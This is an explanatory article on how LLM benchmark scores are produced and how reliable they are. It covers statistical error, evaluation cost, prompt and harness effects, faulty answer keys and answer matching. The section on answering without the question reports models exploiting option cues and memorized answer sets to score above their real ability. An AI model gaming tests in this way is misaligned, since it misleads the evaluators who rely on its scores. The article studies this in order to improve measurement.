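# Evaluating large language models cheaply and reliably: what is wrong with standard benchmarks, and what can replace or shorten them

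## What is a benchmark, and what does its score estimate?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers have turned such programs into chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers compare them using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and adds that they also influence the direction of research. Its example is a neural network's 2012 win on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, which set off the boom in deep learning. Companies now publish benchmark scores with each new model, and researchers check scores during training to see whether a change has helped.

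The score is usually a single percentage, but it is less obvious what that percentage is evidence of. The easiest way to work this out is to follow one item from start to finish.

### One item, from prompt to score

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of the same name, with 12,032 multiple-choice items in 14 subjects, most with ten options. In one physics item, a thin lens has a refractive index of 1.53 and a focal length of 10 inches in air, and the task is to find its focal length under water, which has an index of 1.33. The options run from 10 to 50 inches. According to the key, the benchmark's list of right answers, the answer is H, 35.2 inches.

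The model receives the lens item inside a longer prompt, which is assembled by a harness. This is the software that presents items to a model, runs the model's tools and extracts its answer. The prompt begins with an instruction and five solved physics questions, including one about the magnification of a telescope. Each solution gives a few lines of reasoning and ends with "The answer is" and a letter in brackets. The lens item comes next, followed by its options and an instruction to think step by step.

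GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used a lens formula that wrongly subtracts one refractive index from the other instead of dividing them, and got 26.5 inches. No option matches that, so it chose the closest, 25.2 inches, and ended its response with the letter F.

The harness searches the response for the closing formula and extracts the letter. If it finds none, it tries a second pattern, and if that also fails, it picks an option at random. Here it extracts F, but the correct answer is H, so it records a 0; it would have recorded a 1 for a match. The model's accuracy is the mean of these zeros and ones over all items, which was 72.6% for GPT-4o.

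Each of these steps affects the score. A random pick among ten options is right about one time in ten, so a model that never produced a readable answer would still score around 10%. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's errors attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge, but also 5% to the model choosing no option, 2% to a wrong key and 1% to failed extraction. Keys can be worse than that. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* cites an audit of MMLU, the older test from which MMLU-Pro grew, which estimated that 6.49% of its items contain errors. The auditors flagged 57% of the virology items.

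The score also depends on the mix of subjects, because a plain mean counts every item equally. GPT-4o got 79.2% of the psychology questions right and 51.0% of the law questions, so a version of MMLU-Pro with a larger share of law questions would have given it a lower score.

### Three things a score may estimate

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark. A reader can take this as a fact about the items in the benchmark, as an estimate of how the model would do on all items of the same kind, or as a sign of an ability that matters outside the test, such as doing optics for a camera maker.

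In its *New Report* (2026) on statistical models for AI evaluation, the US standards agency NIST calls a model's result on the items in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and its result on all similar items "generalized accuracy". NIST notes that evaluators often don't make clear which one they want to measure. People usually want to know generalized accuracy, and the benchmark's items serve as a sample. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the exception of a driving theory test with public questions, where the point is to learn exactly those questions.

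*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of questions, but MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond were built by filtering. MMLU-Pro leaves out 5,886 MMLU items that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, and adds harder ones from other sources. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, keeps only the items on which two experts agreed with the key and at most one of three non-experts found the answer. The population therefore has to be something like all the items that would have passed the same filter. Assuming random draws is still useful, because without that assumption we can't estimate how far a score would have moved with other questions, but it deserves less confidence than the formulas built on it suggest.

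Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, such as a conclusion about ability outside the test. In the lens example, the list of options showed that 26.5 inches could not be right and offered other answers to fall back on. A lens designer has no such list. Wang and colleagues concede that multiple choice may miss depth of comprehension that open-ended answers would show. Showing that high scores go with good work requires separate evidence, which adding more items of the same kind does not provide.

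### The standard error

For generalized accuracy there is a simple measure of what chance does. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates. Say the model would get a share p of the whole pool right. One randomly drawn item then contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and the variance of that draw (its mean squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and taking the square root returns it to the scale of the score:

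standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. With 14,000 items, roughly the size of MMLU's test set, it is 0.4 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Test | Items | Standard error at 70% (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
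| Any 100 items | 100 | 4.6 | ± 9.0 |
| HumanEval (Python coding) | 164 | 3.6 | ± 7.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.3 | ± 6.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.4 | ± 0.8 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 | ± 0.8 |

The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. Cutting a test from 14,000 random items to 100 therefore saves over 99% of the work while making the error only about twelve times as large. These statistics are not new, but most published scores still come without an error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations.

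The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but they often aren't. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller treated each problem and its translations as one group, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about only 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

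### Item noise and response noise

A model normally picks each next piece of text at random from the likely candidates, so it may answer the same item differently on different runs. That makes two sources of chance. Item noise comes from the choice of items: another equally good set would have given another score. Response noise comes from the model's varying answers to an unchanged item. (Sida Wang's names for them are data noise and prediction noise.) If every item gets K answers and the item's score is their mean, then

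variance of the score = (item variance + response variance / K) / n

The item variance is how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and the response variance is how much its result on the same item varies across repeated attempts, averaged over items.

Two imaginary models, both with an accuracy of 50%, illustrate the difference between item noise and response noise. The first always answers the same half of the pool correctly and always fails the rest. It gets the same score every time it runs the same benchmark, so all its noise is item noise. The second has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, so all its noise is response noise. On 100 items, the simple formula gives both models a standard error of 5 points, because it estimates the total noise without separating the two kinds.

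Repeated runs reduce only the response variance, so their benefit depends on its share of the total. Miller works through a case in which the items' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the response variance 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, which would narrow the confidence interval by 42%.

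Repeating runs can help much less on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little noise to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They recommend two or three runs to estimate the response noise, with the rest of the budget spent on more problems. They used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of text is, and most of their problems were either easy or far too hard for a given model.

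*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), by contrast, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on 200 multiple-choice items about a scientific simulator, in which 59% of the items flipped between right and wrong. The total score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs. That figure looks too high, since independent coin tosses on all 200 items would give only 3.5. Either a shared cause changed many answers at once, or four runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation accurately. Sida Wang shows that item-by-item results give a far more accurate estimate of response noise than a comparison of a few total scores. Scores also vary less between runs on larger benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs of each model. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on the large benchmarks and 3.1 on the most variable one.

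Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. In his evenly spread example, doing so means the model gets each item either always right or always wrong. The response noise disappears, but the item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run doesn't change. Sida Wang found a similar tradeoff in real data on the differences between models on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark. Item noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and response noise at 0.8, while the total was similar.

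Which noise belongs in the error bar depends on what the score is meant to estimate. For benchmark accuracy the items are given and only response noise counts, so the simple formula gives too wide an interval. For generalized accuracy both count. Zhou and colleagues show what happens when an analyst ignores the distinction and treats five answers to each of 99 problems as 495 separate results. The interval comes out about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for these 99. (Comparing two models on the same items is a separate calculation, in which much of the item noise cancels.)

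*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for two sources of error that both earlier terms leave out: the wording of the prompt and the model that does the grading. A prompt's wording may favor a model on many items, in which case a longer test will not average the error away. The simple standard error is therefore better read as a lower bound.

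### Two measures of agreement

Much of the work on cheaper evaluation involves predicting a model's score on the full benchmark from its results on a subset of the items. Researchers usually judge such a short test in two ways.

One measure is the mean absolute error, which is the estimation error averaged over models. The estimation error is the absolute difference between a model's predicted and actual full-benchmark scores. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) reports the mean absolute error for random subsets of one agent's benchmark, tested on 287 runs. It was 10.5 points with 10 items and 2.9 with 100. The square-root rule would predict 3.3 for 100 items. The actual error was slightly lower because those 100 items made up a fifth of the benchmark, so only the rest had to be estimated.

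Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures how far two tests put models in the same order. It is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten models form 45 pairs. If a short test reverses 6 of them, tau is (39 − 6) / 45 = 0.73. Identical orders give 1, fully reversed orders −1, and unrelated orders about 0. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2, here 13%, which is perhaps easier to interpret. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites 0.7 to 0.8 as the level from which a ranking becomes useful in practice, which still leaves 10 to 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

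A short test can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) report both kinds in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. A test that scores every model 10 points too high has a perfect tau and a mean absolute error of 10. A test that is never off by more than a point can still misorder models that are half a point apart. Tau also gives a misordered pair the same weight whether the two models are nearly equal or are the best and the worst. Both measures treat the full benchmark score as the truth, although on a test the size of GPQA Diamond that score has a standard error of about 3 points.

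Full benchmarks have other problems, which a faithful short version either inherits or is designed to avoid. Running every item on every model has become expensive, especially when an agent takes many steps on each task. Scores also depend on how the prompt words the question and how the harness reads and marks the answer. A high score may also reflect memorized answers if the model's training data contained test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination.

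## Why has it become expensive to run a benchmark?

In 2022, Stanford's HELM, a collection of 42 tests, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees for each commercial model, and about $100,000 for all 30 models, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Each benchmark item has since become more expensive to run, because models now reason at length before they answer and many benchmarks consist of tasks that take an agent dozens of steps.

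### The factors of the bill

Companies sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge one price for input tokens (the prompt) and a higher one for output tokens, which include the model's reasoning even where the customer can't see it. The bill for comparing several models is roughly

cost = models × runs × items × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + grading)

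with the tokens and the grading counted per item. Because the factors multiply, testing ten models three times costs thirty times as much as testing one model once. Some agent tests also need machine time. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, which Hugging Face prices at $2,700 before the first token.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPQA Diamond is a short test of 198 science questions. Assuming 300 tokens per prompt, running it costs about 50 cents if the model replies with just a letter, $16 if it first reasons for 2,000 tokens per question, and $159 if it reasons for 20,000. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro would cost about $1,000.

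An agent test costs more because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness typically resends the task's history at every step. Suppose a test has 50 tasks of 50 steps each. In each task, the first prompt has 5,000 tokens, and each step adds 500 tokens from the model and 1,000 from its tools. The input grows to 78,500 tokens by the last step and totals 2.09 million tokens over all 50 steps, compared with 25,000 tokens of output. At full price, each task costs $17.70 and the whole test costs $885.

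Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, which is text its servers have stored from an earlier call. If every repeated token gets that price and storing the text is free, the test costs $101.

| Test | Input tokens per item | Output tokens per item | Cost per item | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, letter only | 300 | 5 | $0.003 | $0.50 |
| GPQA Diamond, short reasoning | 300 | 2,000 | $0.08 | $16 |
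| GPQA Diamond, long reasoning | 300 | 20,000 | $0.80 | $159 |
| 50 agent tasks, with caching | 2.09 million | 25,000 | $2.03 | $101 |
| 50 agent tasks, no caching | 2.09 million | 25,000 | $17.70 | $885 |

Three runs of ten such models would cost about $3,000 with caching and $26,550 without it. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total input.

Prices per token also differ widely. OpenAI charges $10 for input and $50 for output on GPT-6 Astra, five times its prices for GPT-6 Sol. But a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them. AutoformBench tests formal mathematical proof, and on the 129 tasks that all nine tested models solved, the older GPT-5.6 Sol typically cost 5.7 times as much as the cheapest model for the task, while Astra cost 2.7 times as much. Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's at current prices, but it needed about a third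 as many turns.

Grading a multiple-choice answer costs almost nothing because a program can compare the chosen letter with a key, but grading long output can cost more than producing it. In PaperBench, an agent reproduces 20 research papers from scratch, and a judge model (a language model used as a grader) checks the results against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face estimates that the agent's work costs about $8,000. Grading with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, adds $1,320, while the larger o1 would add about $16,600. Human grading can cost many times more than the answers even when they are short. An expert who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each answer would charge $1,980 to grade 198 answers that cost $16 to produce.

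### Falling prices and rising bills

Token prices have dropped quickly, so one might expect benchmarking to get cheaper every year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested this with data from April 2024 to late 2025. They took the number of tokens that each model had used on a benchmark, as recorded by the research group Epoch AI, and multiplied it by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then fitted the equation

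log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. On a set of mock problems for the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it fell by a factor of 11.7. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported faults in open-source software, was 4.7, but it rests on so few models that the data are also compatible with no fall. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Across all models, prices fell more slowly, by factors of 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 a year respectively.

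When Gundlach and colleagues stopped holding the score constant, the decline disappeared. The cost of running GPQA Diamond on the models in their data rose over the period, and the average cost of SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly level, although running it on some models had come to cost thousands of dollars. They attribute this to evaluators wanting to test the newest models, which are larger and reason at greater length. In their hypothetical example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

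*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues for a much steeper estimate, that the cost of benchmarking frontier models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The estimate appears in the 2026 version of *The Price of Progress* and covers the cost of running whichever model held the record at the time on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and AIME. It rests on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. Growth at the top of that range can't continue for long, since it would turn a $100 run into a $580,000 run within three years. It is safer to conclude that testing the best current model has become more expensive, while testing a fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

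Some of the rise in scores came from this extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose 48% faster (on the logit scale) than scores adjusted for the price of the run. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, they rose only 12% and 14% faster. These data don't cover the newer agent benchmarks, where the agents' long histories make runs even more expensive.

### Three measured bills

The best-documented costs for agents come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A run of ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average, while a run of Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, cost over $450. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a total of about $46,000 after the leaderboard's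 team had added more runs. The median run of GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, cost $140, and the most expensive cost $2,829.

Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 and got 42%. These runs differed in both model and harness, so they can't show how much each contributed to the ninefold difference in cost, though Kapoor and colleagues present it as an effect of the harness.

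*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) was more expensive. It gave nine models 341 theorems from advanced mathematics to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of up to $200 per theorem for each model. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606 at list prices. Failed runs made up 45% of the total but 61.8% of the cost, averaging $57 each compared with $28 for a successful run. This is partly because a successful agent stops as soon as it has a proof, while an unsuccessful one can keep trying until its budget runs out. The harness also normally doesn't let an agent give up until it has spent a tenth of its budget.

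Nearly a quarter of the money, $29,921, went on 59 theorems that no model proved. Those theorems didn't help to rank the models, and neither did the 129 that every model proved, so only 153 of the 341 theorems affected the ranking. Methods that cut the number of items are meant to exploit this kind of redundancy, though nobody could have known beforehand exactly which theorems would be useless for the comparison. A stronger model may also prove some of the 59 next year. Evaluators can save money more simply by lowering the cap, because Arnal and colleagues report how many theorems each model proved at every level of spending.

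The third bill is for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues put it at $26,000 at the most efficient reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the figure, but only for one of two harnesses. In that harness, the standard one, which carries forward just the notes the model keeps, the run at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, the least of six runs at different settings. With reasoning switched off, the score was 35.2% and the cost was $49,791, possibly because a model that doesn't plan makes more moves, and each move requires another call to the model.

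The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations. In that harness, a run at maximum effort cost $17,332 and scored 98.6%. Astra's best score, 99.9%, cost $18,817. Both prices are below $26,000. The twelve runs of this one model cost about $358,500 in total. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

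### Who pays, and what they leave out

Tens of thousands of dollars is a small sum for a company that has spent $50 million or more training a model, but it may be a university group's entire budget for a project. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Gundlach and colleagues observe that such costs have shifted independent testing towards private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford it but publish only part of their data.

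Outside safety testers face a similar problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that benchmarks for hacking skills are becoming prohibitively expensive to build as larger tests use more computing power. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks.

Developers pay for evaluation repeatedly because they also test models during training. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, for each of its 16 Pythia models. Running a test the size of MMLU on all 2,464 checkpoints would require about 34 million answers. Hugging Face cites a warning by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints may cost more than training. This is mainly a concern with small models, which are cheap to train.

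To save money, evaluators usually cut repeat runs first. Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once, and eight runs of each would have raised their bill to about $320,000. Arnal and colleagues also scored a single run per theorem and repeated only 72 theorems, with two models. This seems to have done little harm, since each model got the same result in all three runs on 69 of the 72. Relying on a single run can do more harm on other benchmarks. Hugging Face cites results on τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. A user who needs a dependable agent would care about the second figure, which a single run can't measure.

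Evaluators also save money by using cheaper models as baselines. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. They used the cheaper Sonnet 4 instead, so their results on that benchmark compare the other models with a weaker baseline than they used elsewhere. Cheap baselines are also worth keeping because they can show when a more elaborate system is no better. In an earlier study that Hugging Face describes, simple agents did better than elaborate ones on the coding test HumanEval at a fiftieth of the cost.

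Re-testing after release is even rarer. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues argue that high costs lead developers to evaluate a model once, at release, although companies sometimes change a model already in service. Their benchmark costs less than $50 to run, so they can repeat it every day.

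## How far does a score depend on how questions are asked and marked?

Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a test with four options per item and guesses blindly at the rest. A quarter of its guesses on the other 40% will come out right, so it will score about 70%. For a model that knows a share a of the answers on a test with k options,

expected score = a + (1 − a) / k

Guessing also narrows the gaps between models. A second model that knows 80% of the answers will score 85%, so a 20-point lead in knowledge becomes a 15-point lead in the score. With ten options, the two models would score 64% and 82%. An evaluator could reverse the formula to remove the effect of blind guessing, but models often guess better than chance because the options contain clues.

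### Answering without the question

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) deleted the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked 17 open models to select the correct answer from the options alone. Qwen2-72B picked the right option on 48.8% of MMLU items, where random guessing would give 25%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% this way, compared with 89.2% on the normal test.

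To find the cause, Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, which made almost no difference. But when they replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell to 35.3%. They concluded that the main cause was contamination, meaning that the models had memorized particular sets of options along with the answers. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B on 15 MMLU subjects, and its options-only accuracy on those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. This shows that contamination can produce the effect, but not that it did so in the other models. Accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects left out of the training, so the model had probably learned something about what right answers look like.

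Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, provide stronger evidence for such cues. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and tested it on held-out items. It scored 39% on MMLU and 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per item. Even DeBERTa, a small text classifier, did better than chance.

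Some of these cues are crude. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question on exothermic reactions whose options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. This shortcut stopped working when a gas stove replaced the engine.

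But they also found more legitimate methods in the models' written reasoning, such as ruling out false statements or working out what the missing question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct the question for an item from ARC, a school science test, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where it then answered correctly and 9% of cases where it failed. This evidence is weak, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer. Still, a high options-only score doesn't by itself show that a test is worthless, since the test is meant to measure some of the skills involved.

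Normally a model sees both the question and the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. They used each model's accuracy on free answers as *a* in the formula above, and counted any excess over the predicted score as exploitation of the options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, which the formula predicts guessing would raise to 83%. With options, nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90%.

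On the lens item, GPT-4o chose the option closest to its own wrong result, but this method explains only part of the gap. Raman and colleagues saw it in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them. Strict marking may also explain some of the gap, because their program graded free answers by fixed rules and could mark a number wrong for having one digit too many.

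### The order of the options

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times on each model, with every correct answer at A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. A model unaffected by answer position would get the same score each time. The table gives the difference between each model's highest and lowest scores, in percentage points.

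| Model | Letter only | Letter only, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The solved examples in a prompt can make the bias worse, possibly because their answers favor certain letters. Reasoning usually reduces the bias. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune, but they tested this on only two DeepSeek models. The bias is also larger outside English. GPT-5.2's spread was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

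These figures overstate the effect on an ordinary MMLU score. MMLU spreads its correct answers evenly over the four letters, so a model that picks A too often gains on items where A is correct and loses on others.

The labels on the answer options affect scores, as do the options' positions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), which covers 20 older models, attributes part of models' preference for certain options to the letters themselves. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li found that replacing A, B, C and D with i, ii, iii and iv could change accuracy by about 10%. One remedy is to give every option the same label, so that a model has to answer with the option's text. Nowak, Cadet and Chin report in *ABCD* (2026) that this cut the variance between orderings to a third in their tests.

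### Prompts, extraction and the harness

Many benchmarks use exact-match marking, in which an answer counts only if it is identical to the key. If the key is "B", a response of "B. Firewall" fails. A prefix match, which checks only how the response begins, would accept it. Other harnesses compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options and take the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything.

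Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured such choices on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. Their most extreme results came from settings that broke the test for a particular model:

| Change in the procedure | Model and test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop cutting off the response at the first line break | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0% | 85.9% |
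| Raise the output limit from 5 to 16 tokens | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Replace exact match with prefix match | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Leave out unreadable answers instead of marking them wrong | Gemma-4, CTI-Bench root-cause task | 0.2% | 100% |
| Compare probabilities instead of reading a written answer | Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Compare probabilities instead of reading a written answer | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9% | 59.2% |

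The 100% score counts only the two responses out of 1,000 that the harness could parse, both of which were correct. GPT-5.4 scored almost zero on SecEval because the company serving the model rejects any request for fewer than 16 tokens, so the harness was marking error messages. A careful evaluator would notice a score near zero, but the last two rows are more worrying because all four scores look plausible, even though Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points with one method and Gemma-4 leads by 27 with the other.

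Typical effects were much smaller. Among the models that a change affected, the median shift was 1.3 points for the extraction rule and 2.8 points for the choice between probabilities and written answers. On a task about identifying attack techniques, choosing between a bare prompt, a prompt with examples and a request for reasoning changed the median model's score by 7 points and one model's score by 40.

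Two groups can easily get different scores for the same model on the same test without either making a mistake. The paper that introduced CyberMetric specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but the script released with it in effect always picks the most likely token. When Berriche and colleagues ran the model Primus-Merged both ways, the scores differed by 40 points, and 274 of the 500 items changed between right and wrong. Across CyberMetric and seven other benchmarks, 44 of the 72 settings they examined could not be reproduced from the documentation alone.

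Running all eight benchmarks in a single harness with consistent rules moved nine of the ten models by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. This harness isn't neutral either, since it uses a language model to read the answers. But it stores every raw response, so anyone can apply a different marking rule without paying for new answers. Changing the prompt, the reasoning budget or the tools requires new runs, and the effect can be just as large, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in ARC Prize's two harnesses shows.

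### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. More generally, with a share e of wrong keys,

score = a × (1 − e) + m × e

where a is the model's accuracy on the sound items and m is the share of the wrong keys that it happens to match. A model that is right on only 97% of the sound items but has memorized all the wrong keys would score 97.2%, and so beat the perfect model. Above the ceiling, a higher score is a sign of memorization or of mistakes shared with whoever wrote the key.

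MMLU-Redux, an audit of MMLU, found an error rate that implies a ceiling of about 93.5% on that test. Harder tests can have a lower ceiling, because a wrong answer key makes an item look difficult. A benchmark builder who discards every item that current models are marked as getting right will keep the items that the models answered correctly but the key marks as wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough repair of a hard test. Experts checked all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and models attempted each item eight times as a further check. Only 668 items passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so they don't affect scores.

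On the text-only items whose question or answer had been corrected, accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%, depending on the model. Over the whole test, scores rose by 8 to 12 points. Together, these gains imply that about a quarter of the test's items had a corrected question or answer. Models helped to propose and check the corrections, which may have biased some of the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give.

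Despite these large changes, the seven models in the published results stayed in the same order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moved slightly ahead of Qwen3-Max, which had previously tied with it. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models on medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys without seeing the models' answers and objected to 136. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the keys, upheld 125 of those objections. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and again changed the order only by separating a tied pair. The audit relied on models, which may make the same mistakes as the models under test.

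Auditors can't afford to have experts check every item, so they look for suspicious ones. On 94 questions in the medical study, all twelve models disagreed with the answer key and at least eight chose the same other answer. The objection to the key was valid for 59 of these questions. Simple disagreement between the models and the key is a weaker signal. Berriche and colleagues used it to flag items in their cybersecurity tests, and an automated check confirmed an error in only 24% of those it examined.

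Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, got better results with a statistical model that jointly estimates each language model's ability and each item's difficulty. Of the items they flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer key, compared with 3% of the others. They also traced errors that benchmark builders had copied from older datasets into new ones.

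### Free answers with a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. The model under test is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, given the question and a reference answer, then checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. They call this answer matching. The second model doesn't need to solve the problem, so a small one may be good enough.

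They measured agreement with a trusted grading using Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option on problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options. A far larger model that graded without the reference answer reached 0.72. Chandak and colleagues graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand. Recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

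On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and the best model scored 60%. Evaluating 17 models with answer matching, in which a language model checks each written answer against a reference answer, cost no more than evaluating them with multiple choice. The models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one if none matched their answer.

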